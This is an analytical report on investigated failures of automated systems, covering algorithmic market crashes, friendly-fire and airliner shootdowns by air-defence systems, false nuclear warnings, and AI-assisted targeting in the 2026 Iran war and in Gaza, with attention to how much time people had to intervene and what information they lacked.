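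In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues nonetheless concluded that fast traders contributed to the crash by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". Suppose that only ten offers to buy remain at the current price, and an investor wants to sell ten contracts. A fast firm that sees the offers running out sells into them first, so the investor has to take the next price down. E-mini prices move in steps worth $12.50 a contract, so the investor loses $125. Such selling costs slower traders a little in a quiet market, and in a falling market it also removes the last offers at each price sooner.

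Fast traders were found to have behaved normally on 6 May, but they rarely hold more than 3,000 or 4,000 contracts, so they could absorb only about 5 per cent of a 75,000-contract sale. On most days they sell what they buy to a longer-term investor within minutes. On 6 May other traders did eventually take the contracts, but only at a much lower price. The fast firms' enormous trading volume therefore did not mean they could cushion a large sale.

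### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

A preliminary official report came out 12 days after the crash, and Schapiro and Gensler's *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) announced the final report on 1 October. Neither mentioned Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American authorities charged him in April 2015, almost five years after the crash.

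US authorities accused Navinder Sarao of spoofing, or placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Sarao's software kept several large offers to sell a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they suggested heavy selling pressure but almost never traded. According to the CFTC's complaint, these offers were worth $170 million to $200 million on 6 May 2010 and made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all offers to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

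Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea did not settle whether he had caused the crash. According to the complaint, he cancelled the offers at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall began. In 2017 Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the order book and concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, which they attributed to market conditions combined with the mutual fund company's sale. Sarao had also spoofed on many other days without a crash. That does not by itself clear him, because the mutual fund company had also made a sale at least as large within the previous year, and nothing like 6 May followed. Sarao may have made a thin market slightly thinner, but nobody has shown that he did more.

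### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's failure was simpler, because it began inside one firm. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for retail investors, and Knight had written new code so that its customers could take part. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault through nine years of small decisions:

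1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded. Power Peg needed that count to know when to stop, but Knight didn't test it again.
3. In 2012 Knight's programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, to switch on the new retail code. They intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.
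4. In late July a technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule that a second person should check.

When the market opened, seven servers read the flag correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which didn't register when a customer's order had been filled and kept sending more orders. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares while handling 212 customer orders. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold short.

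Knight could have prevented the failure that morning. Between 8:01 and the start of trading at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account for unmatched trades. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it fell behind when volume was high. Technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth.

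Knight's $460 million loss from 45 minutes of trading averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The rate is only an average because the final loss depended on the prices Knight got when it disposed of the positions. The trades came at nearly 1,500 a second. If someone had cut the connection after one minute, Knight would have lost about $10 million at that rate, not much more than the $7.5 million it lost in October 2011 when another of its systems traded on leftover test data. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the particular fault behind that earlier loss.

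An automatic limit would have been much quicker than a person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in under a second. That limit might have been too low for a busy day, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds.

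Knight's computers did the damage faster than anyone could follow, but its staff had most of an hour to stop them. They could have disconnected the router without knowing why it was failing. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide employees in a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technicians therefore looked for the cause when they should have disconnected the router. Knight survived only with $400 million from outside investors, and merged with a rival the next year. SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, which had lost about that much every 70 seconds during the incident.

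### Treasuries, sterling and crypto

In October 2014 the market for American government debt moved violently without anybody making an obvious mistake. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues, describes how weak retail sales figures lowered yields at 8:30 a.m., and how yields swung suddenly an hour later with no apparent news. The ten-year yield fell 16 basis points between 9:33 and 9:39, and had gone back up by 9:45. The equivalent rise and fall in price was about 1.4 per cent, which is unremarkable for a share but very large for what Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015) calls a risk-free benchmark.

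The U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC spent nine months on the inquiry behind *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). Even with records from the main trading platforms, the inquiry "did not reveal a clear, single cause", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists the likely contributors as changes in investors' positions and mood, thinner order books, and changes in who was trading and supplying liquidity. Fast firms did more than half the trading, but they kept trading during the swing, while banks widened their spreads or pulled back.

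Sterling fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar within minutes on 7 October 2016, soon after midnight in London, and then recovered most of the loss. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements investigated and published *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* the following January. It found no single cause, but pointed to less experienced staff on duty and heavy selling at a quiet hour, partly by banks that had to sell sterling as it fell in order to hedge options.

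The committee found that a safety mechanism probably deepened the fall. The Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in its sterling futures, as it had with the E-mini in 2010, but most currency trading takes place elsewhere and continued. Many banks' pricing programs used the futures price as a reference, and some stopped quoting without it.

The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 began when Donald Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Prices fell on exchanges where many customers were betting mostly borrowed money. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced sales, known as liquidations, in 24 hours. A customer who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10 per cent. The exchange's software sells the position shortly before that point, without asking the customer. Each forced sale lowers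 the price a little, which brings other customers closer to being sold out too.

Suppose a 1 per cent fall in price forces borrowers to sell $100 million of assets, and those sales lower the price by another 0.6 per cent. Each fall then causes another 0.6 times as large (a gain of 0.6), and the price falls by 2.5 per cent in total. If half the buyers withdraw, the same sales lower the price by 1.2 per cent, so each fall causes a larger one until no borrowers are left to sell or new buyers appear.

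Some exchanges then forcibly closed winning bets too, because the losers' deposits could no longer pay for them. Hyperliquid, the exchange Tarun Chitra used as his example in a 2025 mathematical study of this last resort, closed about $2 billion of positions this way in roughly 12 minutes. A customer who had bet on a fall in one coin to offset a holding in another could lose that protection without warning. No regulator has authority over all the exchanges involved, so it would be hard to assemble a record like the one the CFTC and SEC had for 2010.

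### Triggers, amplifiers and stops

| | Trigger | What made it worse | What ended it | Official account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | A very large sale in a nervous market | Program tied to volume; fast resale; market makers withdrawing | Five-second halt in futures; in shares, people checking and returning | After 5 months |
| Knight, 2012 | Old code left on one server | Staff removing good code from the other seven | Knight stopped sending orders | After 14 months |
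| Treasuries, 2014 | None identified | Thin order books | Price reversed without a halt | After 9 months |
| Sterling, 2016 | Heavy selling at a quiet hour | Hedging; a halt in futures only | Buyers returned within minutes | After 3 months |
| Crypto, 2025 | Tariff announcement | Forced sales of borrowed positions | Fewer positions left to liquidate; buyers returned | None covering all exchanges |

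In every case with an identified trigger, people triggered the failure by choosing to sell a large amount quickly, leaving out a server or announcing a tariff. Automated systems then turned a manageable problem into a large one, mostly by following simple rules. The 2010 program sold more when trading volume rose, and the crypto exchanges sold when prices fell.

All of the failures lasted long enough for a person to act. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, puts the length of the 2010 crash at roughly 1,000 seconds and human response time at about one second. Knight's orders continued for 2,700 seconds. People were slow because, as Wiener had warned, they didn't know what was happening. Knight's staff had enough information to shut the system down, even though they didn't understand the fault.

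Automatic halts have a mixed record. In slides presented in May 2010, SEC and CFTC (2010) dated that year's rebound to the five-second pause. The timing is striking after 13 minutes of decline, but it is hard to be sure the pause caused the rebound, since buyers might have come back at those prices anyway. A similar pause in 2016 probably did harm. The difference is most likely due to what each halt covered. The 2010 halt covered the contract where prices of American shares tend to move first, so traders elsewhere had reason to wait for it, while in 2016 the exchange halted a small part of a much larger market. Regulators changed several rules after the 2010 crash, partly to halt trading in more places at once.

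### AI agents and the frequency of failures

No published inquiry into a market failure in 2026 appears to name AI agents as a cause, but this is only weak evidence that they are safe. The official accounts of the earlier failures took between 3 and 14 months, so one covering the summer of 2026 might not come out until 2027. An investigator would also need a firm's own files to learn whether a language model had chosen an order. And agents are still rare in the fastest trading, so they have had few chances to cause a crash there.

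These cases can't show how often automated trading fails, because regulators investigate only the failures that become large. Two markets could each have five inquiries in 15 years, even if one had only five faults, all of which became disasters, and the other had 5,000, of which controls caught all but five. Automation is far better controlled in the second market, but the inquiries could look exactly the same.

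In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators who fined the bank in 2024, its controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the rest through to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices fell briefly. If the controls had blocked the whole order, the public would probably never have heard of the mistake.

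The five failures in the table give only a rough idea of how often such failures happen. Even if the list were complete, five independent events between May 2010 and October 2025 would be statistically compatible with an average rate anywhere from one every 16 months to one every nine and a half years. The list is also incomplete, as the Citigroup case shows.

A count of automated failures would need a comparison with markets that people run by hand. The Dow fell by 5.7 per cent on 28 May 1962, when people did all the trading on the exchange floor. The ticker ran so far behind that afternoon that brokers couldn't find out the current price of a share.

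## Investigated failures of automatic air defence and missile warning

Warships and missile batteries record what their radars measured, and often which buttons the crew pressed. After an accident, investigators can compare those records with what people believed at the time, and often tell whether the machine or the crew was wrong. Finding the fault is harder after a market crash because the evidence is scattered among thousands of traders.

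### How the automatic modes work

In Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, a radar detects and tracks an object, a computer compares its movement with stored rules, and a weapon fires if the object fits the rules and the crew has enabled firing.

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own radar and computer, and it serves as a ship's last defence at a range of about a mile. The computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether its path could reach the ship. It doesn't check for a friendly identification signal. Once the gun fires, the radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer corrects the aim. In automatic mode, the gun can fire without human approval. A sailor can press "hold fire", but the gun fires about 75 rounds a second, so it fires about 19 more in the time a simple human reaction takes.

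In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired automatically at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. A few rounds hit the Missouri but did little harm.

Aegis links a long-range radar to a ship's missiles. Its crew writes rules in advance and can switch each one on or off. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists some of the rules active aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes. One labelled an unidentified object as an assumed enemy if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Scharre, who watched Aegis crews train for his 2018 book, described several settings, most of which require a person to act before a missile launches. In the Auto-Special setting, the ship fires at whatever matches an active rule, unless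 someone turns a switch that blocks all firing. The older missiles need the ship's radar beam to find their target in the last seconds of flight, so a crew that notices its mistake after launch can still cut off the beam.

Patriot is a land-based battery with a radar, launchers and a control van. Its software sorts objects into aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In automatic mode, the system fires at objects it has classified as missiles unless an operator intervenes. Operators can hold fire on a single target or prevent all launches by keeping the launchers on standby.

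### Five seconds from the ship

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, American officials told CNN. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers eight miles in 43 seconds but the last mile in about five seconds, too little time for useful deliberation. Press reports did not give the gun's operating mode, so we can't tell whether a sailor approved the burst.

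The frigate USS Stark had a Phalanx gun, but the crew had left it on standby when an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the ship in May 1987. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. American investigators later listed "The Stark incident" among the reasons the captain of the USS Vincennes fired on an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### Patriot crews who trusted the screen

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base. Both men aboard died. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The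 inquiry thought they should have been limited to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Two other safeguards failed. Military aircraft carry a device that automatically answers a coded radio query to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's device didn't answer, probably because it had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

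The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

A person was in the loop here, and the crew followed its rules of engagement. This can hardly be called automation bias, because the crew had almost no evidence against the machine's classification. A second approval from the same crew would have achieved little without new information.

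The Register (2004) reported that on 2 April two Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, a battalion officer who meant only to prepare to fire ordered the launchers from standby to ready, without realising that a battery was in automatic mode, and the missiles launched at once. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar.

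The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counted eight definite interceptions and one probable, and none of the nine did any damage.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot units shot down two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets that the crews engaged. To keep that share to 1 per cent, the crews could have made no more than one such mistake in about 450,000 sorties. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which most objects on the screen would be hostile, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

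The panel wanted Patriot's operators to have more control, but it also blamed the identification signals, which had performed badly in many exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix them. SpaceNews nonetheless took the findings to mean that Patriot had been given too much autonomy.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators had the ship's data tapes, which contradicted much of what the crew remembered:

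| | Recorded data | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A civilian code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude at the decision to fire | Over 12,000 feet and rising | Falling; several recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its assigned airway | Turning to attack |

The wrong code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian flights. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off from there. His equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved, but he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. He announced that the airliner was an F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large display. One officer jumped up and suggested it might be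 a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

In the 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, which it never did. The large displays couldn't show altitude, so anyone who wanted to check it had to use a smaller screen. Rogers' chief adviser on air threats had one directly in front of him but didn't look at it. He testified that he had relied on people he knew to be reliable.

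Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with distance. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, the altitude several people remembered, but this was 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea.

The ship's radar had detected the airliner seven minutes before Rogers decided to fire. He heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before deciding, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell from the desks. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, thought that Rogers effectively had less than a minute. That was enough time to read a number off a screen but too little to investigate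 an unknown aircraft.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. This is strong evidence against treating a human decision as the safe option, since the computer's data was correct and the people around it made the picture less accurate. Whether full automation would have saved the airliner depends on which firing rule the crew had written beforehand. Local orders told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, so a rule to fire at any assumed enemy within ten miles would have killed the same 290 people. A rule covering only objects faster than 1,150 knots would have excluded the airliner.

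The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because Rogers still faced an aircraft that had not responded and was flying straight at him from a military airfield. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported Crowe as saying that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. On this view, the aircraft had to be proved harmless, so missing information counted in favour of firing.

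The frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and not in the gunfight, tracked the same aircraft. The aircraft was not heading for the Sides, whose captain saw that it was at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere.

Stress only partly explains the shootdown. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* describes a 1992 thesis that looked for causes in the ship's organisation, and Fogarty's findings give that explanation some support. Rogers had moved the coordination of air defence to his most trusted officer, who also had to relay reports to headquarters by radio. That left an inexperienced officer at the usual post. When the computer prompted him to select a weapon, he pressed the wrong button five times. Meanwhile, a colleague requested a guidance radar more than 20 times without getting it. Their fumbling delayed the launch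 slightly, but nobody used the extra time to check the aircraft's altitude again.

The inquiry cleared the crew of negligence and said that Iran shared the responsibility. That verdict is open to dispute because the American military was judging its own officers, lacked the airliner's flight recorders, and recorded that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the fight. The data tapes, which favour the airliner, are much harder to dispute.

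### The Gettysburg and its own fighters

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Nobody died. The crew had mistaken the two jets for cruise missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles*. The cruiser and the ships with it had spent several hours fending off drones and missiles, and their aircraft were returning.

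Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a data link that kept dropping out and problems with identification signals and radar. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" on a voice circuit. Word of possible friendly fire was spreading through the command while the cruiser could still fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but that commanders saw what was coming too late to use it.

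The Navy's published explanation is mostly about people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists as causes too little training with the carrier's group, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. Investigators found the captain's decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Fogarty had called Rogers' decision prudent in 1988. The findings may differ partly because the captains had reason to expect different things. Rogers had intelligence warnings of an Iranian attack, while the Gettysburg was escorting a carrier whose aircraft had to return.

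Three days after the Gettysburg incident, an Azerbaijani airliner crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. A preliminary report by Kazakh investigators described holes made by metal objects from outside the aircraft. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to it. The preliminary report didn't establish who had decided to fire, or what that person had seen on the screen.

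### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training scenario that had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of a launch, and ruled out an attack in about six minutes. In that time, the air force sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

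The evidence is weaker for the Soviet case, because the government published no inquiry and most of the details come from Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a satellite warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight the system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he couldn't order a retaliatory strike himself. He had only a few minutes to decide, since a missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour and the leadership would need most of that time.

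Stanislav Petrov reported the alarm as false, mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had faults. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, though missiles so far away might not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. He later put the odds that he was right at about even, and told the BBC he knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

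Petrov's reasoning from the small number of missiles was sound. Suppose, using invented figures, that one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would look that small. A warning of only five missiles would then cut the odds of a real attack by a factor of 50. But the same reasoning would have misled the officers in 1979, because their training scenario included a large attack. They avoided that mistake by checking sensors that the scenario hadn't reached.

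### Who errs, and which cases get an inquiry

As in the market failures, people had time to act but lacked the information they needed. The crew of the Vincennes could have seen it by looking, while the Patriot crew would have needed a working identification signal or a link to headquarters to get it. An extra minute would have helped only if someone had used it to check.

Telling crews to trust their machines less is therefore poor general advice. It would have helped in Kuwait and in Petrov's bunker, but the Vincennes' crew should have trusted the computer over each other. A better rule is to look for evidence from a different source than the first report. Four people on the Vincennes believed the airliner was descending, but investigators couldn't establish that they had reached that view independently.

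As with the market inquiries, error rates for people or machines cannot be calculated from these cases. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said in January 2025 that the Navy's ships had fired about 220 air-defence missiles in 15 months of fighting around the Red Sea. The Gettysburg's shots at friendly jets were about 1 per cent of these, and most of the others led to no public inquiry. False missile warnings are more common than the two famous ones suggest. A Senate report of October 1980 counted about 150 in 18 months that were serious enough for American officers to evaluate. People correctly dismissed all of them, but there was no real attack in that period that they could have missed.

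Even a complete count of engagements can be too small to estimate an error rate precisely. Two of eleven Patriot engagements involved friendly aircraft, which is statistically compatible with a long-run share anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent, even assuming that the next war resembles the last.

Correct decisions not to fire are the hardest to count because they leave no wreckage. The captain of the Sides made such a decision on 3 July 1988, and we know about it only because the Vincennes fired at the same aircraft.

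## AI targeting and autonomous drones in the wars of 2023 to 2026

Most of the targeting software that armies have used in Gaza and Iran since 2023 is designed to handle more targets, not to react within seconds. In Ukraine, both sides have also put AI on the weapons themselves, mainly to keep a drone flying towards its target after its pilot loses contact.

### From sensor to strike with Maven

The fullest account of how American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, in Iran is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on unnamed officials. The Indian broadcaster NDTV has also described what the software does. Together they give roughly this sequence:

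1. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, so that staff don't have to compare separate systems by hand.
2. Machine-learning models mark objects of interest and give each potential target a confidence score.
3. Once someone has confirmed a target, Maven suggests weapons and ranks the possible ways of attacking.
4. Specialists and lawyers review the proposal.
5. A commander orders the strike or asks for further approval.
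6. A ship, aircraft or ground unit attacks.

The software saves time on gathering data, spotting objects and matching weapons to targets, but it doesn't shorten a missile's flight. A Tomahawk cruise missile travels at about 880 km/h, so it takes about 34 minutes to reach a target 500 kilometres away.

A confidence score expresses only how strongly a model associates an object with a category it has learned, such as "launcher" or "building". A model can correctly identify a two-storey building without indicating that it is now a school. Some targets don't come from image recognition at all, because staff can load sites from databases that analysts compiled years earlier.

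NDTV puts Anthropic's language model Claude "at the heart" of Maven but doesn't explain which of these steps it handles.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. NDTV, citing US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, reports 1,000 targets hit on the first day and more than 13,000 by April.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. If a single officer had approved them all on the day, any serious check would have been impossible. But this is a rate of strikes, and staff didn't have to approve targets at the same pace. According to the Los Angeles Times, Centcom was already choosing its Day 1 targets before the war began. The time available for each one depends on how many desks were working in parallel and for how long. The table assumes that people staffed each desk round the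 clock:

| Desks approving targets | Period | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first day | 86 seconds |
| 10 | The first day | 14 minutes |
| 1 | Two weeks beforehand | 20 minutes |
| 10 | Two weeks beforehand | 3.4 hours |

Centcom has published neither number. It also hasn't disclosed how many proposals its reviewers rejected, which would be a better measure of review quality than the number they approved. The number of approvals may differ from the number of targets, since one approval may have covered several targets or one target may have needed several approvals.

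The pace fell after the first day. American forces then hit an average of about 390 targets a day if the count of 13,000 runs to the end of March, or about 200 a day if it runs to the end of April.

*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) points out that the United States bombed more targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign against Iran than the coalition against ISIS had in over six months. Software is only one possible reason for the difference. Another is that American analysts could record Iran's bases, factories and naval yards in peacetime, while ISIS fighters often used ordinary houses and pick-up trucks.

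Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools had cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds, according to Arab News. He didn't name the tools or the processes. Officials cited by Bloomberg made a more modest claim about one task. They said that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. The two claims could both be true if they describe different tasks, but neither gives the time from first detecting a target to hitting it.

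Cooper also said that commanders could decide "faster than the enemy can react" and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. As an admiral describing his own campaign, he had an interest in advertising both its speed and its human control. His statement is good evidence of official policy, but it doesn't show how carefully humans review each decision, since someone who glances at a screen for five seconds before agreeing still makes the final decision.

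### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reports more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children, and Arab News reports at least 168 killed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), an article from an anti-war website, gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, which includes 120 students, 26 teachers and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian officials at first claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), which noted that nobody had independently confirmed the figures.

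The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that it was walled off by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military when staff loaded it into Maven, and the site was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day.

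The officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg blamed a combination of failures. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Hegseth had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, leaving Centcom with one such specialist instead of ten, and planners didn't ask that team to review the site. Some Centcom staff also relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why the staff expected this.

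Accounts of AI's part in the strike seem to conflict. Arab News says the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the attack. Moffett cites officials who blamed old data rather than a fault in the technology. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Much of the disagreement comes from not separating whether AI selected the school from whether people trusted AI to catch a mistake. NDTV is right that public reporting hasn't established that AI selected the school. The wrong label was years old and came from people. There is better evidence that staff relied on software for a check it wasn't performing. This resembles automation bias, except that Maven doesn't seem to have given a false assurance about the site. Staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

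A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some already. This fits the officials' account and also means software could have made the review more thorough without slowing it.

Bloomberg's sources took part in the investigation, but they are anonymous and chose what to reveal. Blaming software and staff cuts also draws attention away from the officers who approved the strike. The satellite images and missile fragments are firmer evidence because others can examine them. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

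It is unclear whether anyone had time to stop the attack partway through. According to a photo caption Fox News published in March, two strikes hit the building about 40 minutes apart. A munitions expert told Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that images and video suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes on the school and the compound. If the caption is right, someone could have cancelled the second strike, but only after learning what the first had hit.

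In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had achieved nothing for human rights.

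The Pentagon had not published its own findings on the Iran school strike by November 2026. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a provision in a House bill that would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the investigation to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee. The deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon kept calling the investigation unfinished.

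### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose buildings and other structures as targets. Arab News repeats a widely quoted claim that analysts went from identifying about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. The claim comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who was describing the short war of May 2021. The implied 730-fold increase compares ordinary years with days of war, when a military has far more people looking for targets. Kochavi also said that Israel attacked only half of the 100 targets.

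Wartime totals are a better comparison. Israel said it attacked about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war, it attacked between 5,000 and 6,000 in 51 days, or roughly 110 a day. The daily rate rose about fourfold, though extra aircraft, bombs and political will may account for part of the increase.

The Israeli military's Lavender system proposed people as targets, rather than buildings. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to the Israeli magazine +972 for an investigation published in April 2024. They said that Lavender had learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones, and then gave nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one point it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The military chose the score at which a person was marked,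 so lowering that threshold produced more targets without new evidence.

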